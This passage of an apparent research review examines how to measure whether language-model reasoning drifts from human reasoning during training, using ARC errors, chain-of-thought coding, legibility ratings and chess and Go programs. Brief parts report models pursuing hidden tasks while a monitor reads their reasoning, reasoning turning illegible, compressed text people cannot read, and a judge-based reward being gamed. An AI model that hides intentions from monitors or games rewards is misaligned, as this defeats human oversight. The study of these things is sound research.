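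About 23% of the human attempts that the method reproduced came from rules that fit at least one of the puzzle's examples. Rules that fit only some of the examples matched a run of examples at the start more often than a run at the end (36% against 16%). This may be because people check examples in order and stop early, or because puzzle designers put the simplest examples first. In about 2% of the reproduced human attempts, and about 7% of Qwen3.5-27B's, the rule fit every example and failed only on the test grid. These rules fit the examples as well as the intended one did, so the resulting answers are arguably not mistakes.

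Another puzzle shows how the categories differ. The rule is to arrange four copies of a pattern in a square, turning each copy a further 90 degrees. Someone who copies the pattern without turning it has left out steps, while someone who reflects it has used the wrong operation. Across the easier puzzles, one of the model settings had almost the same mix of mistakes as people:

| Kind of mistake | People | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort |
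|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature (attribute misselection) | 45% | 46% |
| Missing steps | 12% | 11% |
| Wrong operation on the right parts | 11% | 11% |
| Four rarer kinds together | about 10% | about 10% |
| Unclassifiable | 22% | 23% |

This resemblance may reflect accuracy more than method. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 51% of the puzzles, not far from people's 60%. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81%, and attribute misselection made up 61% of its mistakes. A checkpoint might therefore match the human mix of mistakes because it had reached human accuracy.

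LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from model mistakes, based only on which built-in functions each reconstructed program had gained or lost. The score was how often a classifier rated a model's mistake as more model-like than a person's mistake on the same puzzle, so guessing would give 0.5. With all the model settings pooled, the score was 0.65 to 0.69. One clue was extra arithmetic, which appeared in 10% to 16% of the models' mistakes and about 5% of people's. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the score was still about 0.7, so its mistakes differed from people's in ways that the near-identical mix in the table doesn't show.

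For the two settings that were more accurate than people, the score was only 0.57 to 0.63, which is not reliably above chance. Because stronger models make fewer mistakes, the classifiers had only 197 and 236 model errors to learn from in these two cases, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker settings. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that stronger models make more humanlike mistakes.

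The category labels are fairly rough as well. In a test on 148 artificial mistakes of known kinds, the full procedure recovered the intended category at most 76% of the time. The search nearly always found some program that fit, but when the category was wrong, it had often found a different program with the same output, as with the two children who both got 25.

The study compared models and effort settings, not stages of training. Running the same analysis on checkpoints would be straightforward, but it uses only wrong answers. If a later checkpoint solved a puzzle by a method no person would use, the analysis would miss it because there would be no wrong grid to reconstruct.

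### Following an inferred strategy through training

Inference from answers is possible even without mistakes. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to polite speech, where there is no correct answer. For example, a model reads that someone privately thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, then picks what that person would say from eight options. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing".

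The researchers fitted an equation that psychologists had developed for human speakers. The more useful a phrase is to the speaker, the more likely the speaker is to choose it:

usefulness = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression given,

where the last term is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights ω describe the strategy behind the choices.

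They repeated the fit at evenly spaced checkpoints while training eight versions of two 7-billion-parameter models on preferences. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of this training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the algorithm. A study of drift needs this sort of curve, but this one comes from a social task and a different kind of reward. The equation also includes only three motives, so if training gave a model a fourth, its effect would appear in the weights on those three.

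### Labelling the written working

Spoken or written reasoning can show which steps led to an answer when the answer alone does not. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) searched automatically for models of how people make decisions. When the search used people's spoken reasoning as well as their choices, it found models that predicted behaviour better and had a different structure.

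To compare many pieces of working, researchers use a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for when each one applies. A widely used scheme comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The four habits in their scheme might look like this:

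| Habit | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Checking | "8 × 4 is 32, which is the target." |
| Backtracking | "30 + 25 is already far too high, so try subtracting." |
| Setting subgoals | "First make an 8." |
| Working backwards | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers must make 8." |

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted these habits in the chains of thought.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

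Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning method. Both scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen showed all four habits more often from the start, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained them before starting reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the habits mattered more than the correctness of the solutions. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens didn't help, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement. Llama also caught up when the researchers instead trained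 it on web documents about mathematics that contained the habits, after another model had rewritten the documents as questions, thoughts and answers.

These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among habits a model already has. When Llama started with all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Either of the weakened habits survived if the examples had paired it only with backtracking.

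It is unclear whether any of this made the models less humanlike. Gandhi and colleagues chose habits they associate with expert human problem solvers, but they didn't compare how often the models and people use these habits when playing Countdown. For example, if people check one step in five and training takes a model from one in ten to one in two, the model has picked up a human habit but now uses it more often than people do.

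Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing explicit checks, such as a note that a product was too high. It tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A scheme that counts written checks would record less checking, even though the model still stopped at the right answer.

### People thinking aloud

A fair comparison needs a record of how people solve the same problems. Psychologists get this by asking participants to think aloud. Talking could change how people think, but *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) found little effect on accuracy. Participants solved 49% of the problems while thinking aloud and 53% while silent. The study also used language models to turn the transcripts into graphs of people's reasoning. Two of the researchers drew graphs to check 50 of the models' graphs, which proved close enough to be informative. Coding every transcript with Claude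 took less than two hours.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used the same scheme to score reasoning by people and models. They collected 1,346 spoken records from people solving 30 problems, and one chain of thought per problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 then scored each spoken record and chain of thought for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

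Every element that people used also appeared in the models' working. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models. Part of this gap may come from the difference between speech and writing, because people don't mention steps that practice has made automatic.

The clearest differences appeared when solvers failed:

| Average score | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
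|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When they went wrong, people became much less coherent, while the models stayed coherent but checked less. Borchers and colleagues measured coherence without categories, by turning each utterance into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing it with what came just before. They too describe the model they tested as overly coherent compared with students thinking aloud.

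Differences in accuracy also complicate this comparison. The published averages imply that people got roughly 40% of the problems right and the models roughly 80%. Li and colleagues report that self-awareness, such as doubting one's own ability, was 7.5% more common in people. But people who failed showed more of it than people who succeeded, and people failed more often than the models did. Among correct answers only, the models scored slightly higher on self-awareness (0.87 against 0.82).

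The researchers also compared well-defined problems with open-ended ones, such as analysing a case with no single right answer. On the open-ended problems, people kept track of their goals slightly more, while the models kept track of theirs much less and also checked their work less. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and so check less where there is nothing to verify. This is plausible, but the study didn't include the models' earlier checkpoints. The researchers propose coding checkpoints next to find out which stage of training produces each element.

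### Agreement between coders

A coding scheme is useful only if different coders apply it in the same way. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports good agreement for a scheme with eight actions, such as testing and debugging a solution. Language models labelled the models' working, and two people then relabelled a sample of it. The people's labels agreed with the language models' labels at a κ of 0.816, on the same scale as error consistency.

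High agreement within one scheme doesn't make different schemes comparable. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) counts "Wait, let me check" as monitoring uncertainty and only an actual test of the result as verification. Another scheme might reasonably count both as checking. If a model began to write "wait" more often without testing anything, the second scheme would show an increase in checking that the first would not.

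The same coder should therefore label solutions from every checkpoint and from people. A language model used as the coder might still label polished text more accurately than transcribed speech, so people should check samples of both.

### Strategies that have no category

Even when coders agree perfectly, a scheme that contains only human strategies can't show that a model has found a new one. Everything the model does either fits a human strategy or goes unlabelled, so the scheme can only track how often the model seems to use each one. Gandhi and colleagues expect that future systems may discover new ways of reasoning, which their four categories would not describe.

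Some researchers build the categories from the models' reasoning instead. For *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two people read samples of 725 chains of thought from five models and grouped what they found. When they applied the resulting categories to the rest, some of the reasoning didn't fit, so they added a category for checking code style.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, also based their scheme on the model. They found that R1 defines the problem, breaks it down to reach a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer several times. Later rounds often return to ideas it has already examined, which they call rumination. R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to process, as a humanlike reader might, but it also repeated itself over simple sentences used for comparison. A measure based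 on length alone could have missed this odd repetition. Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS models followed a very different pattern, so a scheme built around one model may not suit another.

One test of a labelling scheme is whether its labels alone can identify which model wrote a piece of working. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) ran a test of this kind, using the four habits as a baseline for comparison with categories derived from the working itself. The same test could compare checkpoints. If other categories could separate early working from late working but the four habits couldn't, training would have changed something the four habits don't cover. A growing share of unlabelled steps would also suggest such a gap.

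### Whether the working produced the answer

All of these schemes describe what a model writes, which may differ from what it computes. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in a sum it had solved another way. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) therefore uses human categories as templates for describing text and does not claim that the model shares the human mechanism.

Researchers often test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the missing text probably wasn't needed. But Li and colleagues point out that this tests the chain as a whole. They suggest changing one element at a time, for example by rewriting a check so that it fails. A model that relies on its checks should then revise its answer instead of continuing as before.

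Gandhi and colleagues' experiments don't show whether any particular check affects the answer it accompanies. They do show that the content of the working matters for training, because examples with checking and backtracking helped Llama learn and meaningless tokens didn't. Qwen later switched to checking without writing it out, which suggests that at least some of its written checks had become unnecessary.

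People may also misreport how they reasoned, so psychologists have compared each statement with an independent record of what the person did. ARC puzzles would allow a similar check on models. A researcher could turn the rule stated in a chain of thought into a program, run it on the test grid and compare the result with the model's answer. If the two grids differed, the model either didn't use the rule it stated or made a mistake in applying it. Repeating the test at each checkpoint would show whether the stated rules came to match the model's answers, including the correct ones, more or less often during training.

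## Human ratings of how intelligible the reasoning is

Coders can only sort a chain of thought into strategies if they can follow it. How well people follow it is also a measure in its own right. If readers can follow a model's reasoning at an early checkpoint but not at a later one, something about the reasoning has changed, though it may be the wording rather than the method.

### What to ask a reader

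"Intelligible" is vague until a researcher gives readers something to do. They can ask readers to:

- rate the chain's clarity, for example from 0 (impossible to follow) to 4 (easy to follow);
- restate a step in their own words, or apply it to new numbers, so that a marker can check whether they understood it;
- predict what comes next, by picking the real next step from several candidates or guessing the final answer from the first half of the text;
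- find an error that the researcher has planted in one step.

Ratings are quick to collect, but they record impressions, and readers may rate fluent nonsense highly. The other tasks have right answers, but their scores can also mislead. A reader who knows the subject may guess the final answer without using the chain, so a control group should see only the question. Repetitive text is easy to predict even if it makes no sense. A reader who suspects every chain will find many planted errors, so some chains should contain none. If readers report an error in 70% of the altered chains and 20% of the intact ones, the useful figure is the difference of 50 percentage points.

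### Agreement between raters

Suppose two people rate the clarity of five chains:

| Chain | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second rater | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They give the same score to only one chain in five. That is as often as chance would produce, so the κ used for error consistency is 0. Yet their scores never differ by more than one point. Weighted κ takes the size of each disagreement into account:

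weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap on the same chain) / (average squared gap over all pairings of the two raters' scores).

The squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same chain averages 4/5, or 0.8. Pairing each of the first rater's scores with each of the second's gives 25 pairs with an average squared gap of 3.2. Weighted κ is therefore 1 − 0.8/3.2 = 0.75.

If all the chains were about equally clear, the average disagreement expected by chance would shrink and weighted κ would fall, even if the raters agreed as closely as before. A sample should therefore include some text that is hard to follow and some that people wrote.

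Experts and lay readers are likely to disagree in predictable ways. An expert may fill in a skipped step without noticing it was missing, while a lay reader gets stuck there. Fully worked steps help beginners but can slow experts down, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Lay readers may also give a chain of reasoning a low score because the problem itself is hard.

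One remedy is to have the same readers rate a person's written solution to each problem. Suppose lay readers give the model 1.5 and the person 2.0, while experts give them 3.0 and 3.5. The experts' scores are 1.5 points higher, but both groups rate the model half a point below the person. We think the gap between the model and the person is a better basis for comparing checkpoints than the raw scores.

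### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of unreadable reasoning is R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the base model's training on text in both languages. The developers' language-consistency reward for R1, the successor, was:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If the target language is English, a chain of 200 words that includes 20 Chinese ones gets a language reward of 0.9. The developers added this reward to the others, so a correct answer with some language mixing still scores higher than a wrong one entirely in English. The language reward matters most when every answer in a group is correct, because the correctness rewards are then equal and differences in language determine which answers become more probable.

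*DeepSeek-R1* compared reinforcement learning with and without this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, but coding performance was slightly worse.

This experiment is better evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of R1-Zero with R1, because its two runs differed only in the reward. R1's developers also made it more readable by first fine-tuning it on thousands of conversational examples. Marjanović and colleagues note that these included some of R1-Zero's reasoning, which people had filtered and corrected.

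Language consistency is only a rough guide to intelligibility. A bilingual reader may easily follow reasoning that mixes languages, and meaningless English gets a perfect score. In a subtler example from Sullivan and Koller, a small Llama model wrote about the cost of a dog after reinforcement learning, when the problem concerned the cost of grooming it. A reader might rate such a sentence as clear, but asking the reader to restate the step would probably expose the confusion.

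### Scores across models and kinds of training

Most published legibility scores come from language models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, review four earlier definitions, and only one of them relies on people's judgments. Their own test measures how much a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker one:

1. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles.
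2. They kept the problems that all 12 models had solved, and cut each chain off at many points.
3. Two small models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters, read each partial chain and tried to finish the problem.
4. The score is the small models' average success rate over all the cut-off points.

More accurate models tended to score lower (correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy (81%) but ranked second to last in helping the weaker models.

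The trend is weak, though. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth in accuracy but first and third in legibility. If we rank the 12 models by their overall results, the correlation is only about −0.17. The models also come from different developers and differ in size, so the comparison can't show how reinforcement learning affected any of them.

The score also rewards thoroughness. OpenReasoning-32B came second with chains averaging 5,716 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B came seventh with chains averaging 686, though many people would rather read the shorter ones. The two small models produced very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.90), which shows that they benefit from the same kind of text but doesn't show that people do.

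*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares different kinds of training by having a language model (GPT-OSS 20B) rate each chain of reasoning from 0 to 4, a method from Emmons and colleagues (2025). Training for correct answers alone lowered the average score by 2.1 points compared with the starting model. Training the model to make more use of its written reasoning raised the score by 1.5 points.

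These differences are in the direction that the argument for drift predicts, but they are small. One version of the trained model averaged 94.1, so the scores are evidently out of 100, and a 2.1-point difference is less than a tenth of a point on the original scale. Scores so close to the maximum also suggest that the rating was too easy to reveal much.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Another Claude model, Mythos Preview, graded about 2,900 test sessions per model for "illegible thinking". It gave Mythos 5 clearly higher scores than three earlier models, including itself. The sessions mainly tested conduct, such as honesty and cooperation with misuse, so they provide little evidence about how the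 model solves problems.

Anthropic's review of the training itself bears more directly on drift. The developers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training, had other Claude models summarise them, and read some of the results. In a few reinforcement learning tasks, long chains of thought filled up with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. The most extreme case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model's attempts at this puzzle began in understandable language, but most of the long ones gradually became incomprehensible.

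The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person. So it hadn't lost the ability to write clearly, and the change would not have shown up in a test of only its final answers.

Length may explain some of this. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 also produces nonsense when its context or chain of thought gets too long. A later checkpoint that writes more will reach such lengths more often, even if its first thousand tokens are as clear as before. Comparing passages from the same position in each chain would help separate the two effects.

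OpenAI's models show similar oddities. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, published by the independent evaluator METR, that includes the phrase "Ear illusions". A forum post, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, points out that published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains some of the same odd words as the earlier o3's, such as "marinade" and "illusions". It also cites OpenAI's system card as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex mixes languages more than earlier models did. The post suggests that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may share a base model, in which case they aren't three independent examples. A few published fragments also can't show how common such text is.

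The strange text may still help the model. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from reasoning models' chains of thought considerably reduced performance.

Text that is hard to read can still reveal what a reader is looking for. In one set of tests, Anthropic had models pursue a hidden task while another model monitored their reasoning. Mythos 5 produced denser reasoning than Mythos Preview but was generally worse at hiding its intentions.

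### When the grader resembles the model

Model graders are cheap enough to score every checkpoint, but researchers need to check them against people. They can have people rate a random sample of the same chains, then compare the weighted κ between the grader and a person with the weighted κ between two people. If people agree with one another at 0.75, a grader that agrees with them at 0.70 is nearly as good as another person, while one that agrees at 0.40 is a poor substitute.

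The sample should include text from the latest checkpoints, because a grader may agree with people about ordinary prose but not about invented shorthand.

A grader that can solve the problem itself may fill in whatever a chain leaves out, and so find the chain clearer than a person does. Sullivan and Koller guarded against this by not showing the question to the models that read the partial chains.

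Another reason is that language models may read text differently from people. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which models, when prompted, compressed text into a form that people couldn't read but models still could. A grader from the same family as the model may also share its habits of wording.

Their own results allow a rough test of this. They trained five copies of each model by supervised fine-tuning and five by reinforcement learning, with different random seeds. In one test, three instruction-tuned models read the partial chains: a Llama, a Qwen and an OLMo, so the Llama and Qwen chains each had one reader from their own family. In another, the readers were the model's "siblings", the other copies with the same kind of training. The figures below summarise how much easier the chains were to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, with negative values meaning harder:

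| Model | Instruction-tuned readers | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

For every model, reinforcement learning looked more favourable when measured with siblings than with instruction-tuned readers. This held when Sullivan and Koller compared copies with similar accuracy. The gap was largest for Qwen, which showed almost no difference with instruction-tuned readers but a large improvement with siblings.

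The siblings' own training also differed, and the copies with reinforcement learning may just have been better readers, so shared habits are not the only possible explanation. A developer who used each checkpoint to grade its own text would have the same problem, since both the text and the grader would be changing. Using one fixed grader for every checkpoint, preferably from another model family, avoids this.

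### Clear reasoning and humanlike reasoning

Even perfect ratings of intelligibility would measure something different from how humanlike the reasoning is, because people's own working is often hard to follow. A mathematician's notes may consist of half-finished equations and arrows that mean nothing to a colleague. The chemistry student's only words while thinking aloud, "Two atoms", would get a low score for clarity even though they came from a person solving the problem.

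Some of the models' unusual wording is similar. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of recent Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Most people wouldn't understand it, but a busy programmer might have written it. Even the card-puzzle text is partly humanlike. It contains a German swear word and a long "AAARGH", and some of its symbols seem to be ordinary notes about which card goes where, though few people would join hundreds of such notes with hyphens and skull emojis.

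Conversely, an explanation can be clear without matching the process it describes, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. More generally, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a model's answer was correct, it was hardly possible to tell from the text alone which steps had influenced that answer.

Some measures combine how humanlike the reasoning is with how easy it is to follow. Anthropic defines illegible thinking as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". It isn't obvious how a grader should score humanlike shorthand that is difficult to follow, or an unfamiliar method with a very clear explanation.

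Raters would ideally judge separately whether they can follow the chain of reasoning and whether a person working on the problem could have written it. For the second judgment, they need examples of people's rough working and spoken reasoning. If they see only textbook solutions, they may judge a model humanlike because its reasoning is tidy.

### Training for a better score

If developers reward readable reasoning, a model can earn the reward by solving problems in a more familiar way or by describing the same method in more familiar words. Both would raise the ratings, but only changing the method would make the problem solving more humanlike.

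The language reward in the experiment kept the text in one language while accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same. We would expect this result if the model used the same methods and wrote them down differently. It isn't proof, because different methods can be equally accurate.

When a reward is based on a model's judgment, training can also reinforce outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly. DeepSeek-AI saw this with its helpfulness reward, which kept rising during one training run while performance on programming competition problems fell. A readability grader that overrates headings and confident summaries could cause the same problem.

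Legibility scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether training rewarded readable text. If it did, a rise in scores might reflect only that reward, and a fall would be stronger evidence that the model's reasoning had changed. To separate the effect of wording from that of method, a researcher could have one fixed model rewrite the reasoning chains from every checkpoint in the same plain style, without adding or removing steps, and check a sample by hand. If raters still found the later chains harder to follow, the difficulty would more likely come from the steps than from the wording.

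## Chess and Go programs followed through training

Researchers can compare a chess program's moves with a person's without raters or a coding scheme, because the moves either match or they don't. They can also follow a game program from its first random moves until it plays better than any human, and compare it with people at every stage. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move a person played.

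McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, explain why chess is suited to measuring how humanlike a program is. Chess programs have been superhuman since about 2005, so a lack of ability doesn't stop them from matching people. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the records include each position and the time taken to move. Ratings also measure skill precisely, from beginners to world champions. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

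The noise ceiling for this measure is well below 100%, because players in the same position often choose different moves. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so researchers can't calculate the ceiling directly. A practical substitute is the accuracy of a network trained on human games, which gives a minimum for how predictable human moves are.

The measure also counts only the program's first choice, so it can't detect overconfidence. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move matching for not capturing how much human decisions vary.

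### AlphaGo before and after reinforcement learning

The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was trained in much the same sequence as a language model. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network was first trained to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 57.0% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Small gains in accuracy at this stage brought large gains in playing strength, so the network became stronger and more humanlike at the same time.

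The researchers then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. As with R1-Zero's correct answers, training raised the probability of every move in a won game, including the bad ones. After training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

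Another AlphaGo result hints at how far the copy's moves had drifted from human ones, which a win rate doesn't measure. The program picks its moves with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses a network to suggest which moves to try first. The search worked better with suggestions from the original network, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver, Huang and colleagues suspect this is because people choose a "diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. If so, the copy had lost variety, much as language models do after preference training, and move-matching accuracy could easily fail to reflect this.

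### The AlphaGo Zero curve

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It started from random weights and played against itself, using a tree search to choose each move. The search produced better move probabilities, π, than the network's own probabilities, p. Training then pulled p towards π, and pulled the network's prediction of the result, v, towards the actual result, z, by minimising

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²,

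where the last term discourages large weights θ. The improved network guided the next round of searches, and the cycle repeated.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), measured how well the network predicted professional players' moves at each iteration of self-play. They compared it with a network of the same design that had learned from amateurs' games:

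| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks of layers | 3 days | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% |

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so random play would match about 0.4% of human moves. Self-play therefore brought the network's match rate most of the way to that of the human-trained network, without showing it any human moves. The program also became far stronger and was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours.

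The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The gap of 5.3 percentage points is weak evidence for this, since the human-trained network also failed to match 45.7% of the moves. The larger network trained on far more self-play and matched professionals slightly better. This is evidence against a steady drift away from human play, but the network's size could explain the difference.

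The accuracy figures are averages over all positions, so they also don't show changes in particular parts of the game. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners study early. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals often play, but it later switched to a variation that people had not known. Its choice of corner sequence therefore became more like that of professionals and then less so.

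A program may judge human games better than another program while choosing human moves less often. In the paper's table of results, the self-play network has an error of 0.177 when predicting who would win professional games, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network of the same size. The paper's text, however, says that the human-trained network made the better predictions.

In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin uses the curve to judge how well people play. He argues that because AlphaGo Zero is far better than any professional and disagrees with professionals on about half of their moves, at least half of the professionals' moves must be suboptimal. He admits that this treats moves as independent when they are parts of longer plans. We'd add that a position can have several equally good moves, so a different choice isn't always a mistake. We can't use a low match with a stronger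 program to measure how much worse people play, or a high match to conclude that the program thinks like them.

### Why a weaker engine is not more humanlike

If superhuman programs play unlike people because they are too strong, weakening them should make their play more humanlike. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900, each with about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

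The researchers compared three families of program. Stockfish is a conventional engine that searches through possible moves, and they limited it to 15 different search depths. Leela is an open-source program built on the same method as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. They tested eight versions of Leela from different points in its self-play training. Maia has a similar network to Leela's but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating range.

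The table gives the highest accuracy that some of these versions reached and the ratings of the players they matched best:

| Program | Best-matched players | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
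| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

(Leela's internal ratings only rank its versions and aren't comparable with players' ratings.)

Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version was generally the best predictor, although it plays far better than they do. A likely reason is that limiting the engine's search depth does not make it err the way people do. The engine misses whatever lies beyond the limit but little within it, while a person may overlook an immediate capture yet know from experience that a slow attack will succeed.

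Stopping self-play early didn't produce a humanlike weak player either. Leela's accuracy varied little with the rating of the players it was predicting. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't play like any of these groups in particular. Maia's accuracy peaked at or slightly above the rating it was trained on and fell for players rated higher or lower. Its lowest result, from the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, was 46%, which equaled Leela's highest.

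Leela's rise from 26.3% to 46.0% suggests that self-play brings a program closer to people, at least from a random start. Part of this rise comes from strength alone, because some positions have one clearly good move, such as recapturing a piece, that any competent player will find. All the networks matched people more often in such positions, and less often when the person had made a mistake. Accuracy creates the same problem for error consistency, and human mistakes are again the more informative cases. Maia predicted even serious blunders better than Leela almost everywhere.

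It is less clear how much the match changes late in self-play. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested Leela versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 and found nearly the same average accuracies: 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0%. They used different games and players from the 2020 study, and the labels may not refer to the same versions or settings. We trust the early rise, which AlphaGo Zero also showed, more than any trend in the strongest versions.

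### Better predictors of human moves

Maia-2 replaced the separate Maia models with a single network that receives both players' ratings. This made its predictions more consistent across skill levels. As the stated rating rose, the probability of the correct move rose steadily in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia models. This consistency helps when comparing checkpoints with novices and experts, because an erratic human reference could make a checkpoint seem to gain or lose skill when it hasn't.

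Later models have raised the accuracy further. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Monroe and colleagues compare these models on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

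| Predictor | Receives earlier moves or positions | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, was not designed to play chess, but it may have seen many games in its training text. It also had an advantage over the Maia models because it received the full record of the game. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions substantially improved Maia-3's accuracy. Under the rules of chess, these positions are almost irrelevant to the best move, but people follow plans, so their earlier moves help predict the next one.

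Adding search can make a program's moves less humanlike, but it doesn't always. In the 2020 study, adding a small tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points with this search.

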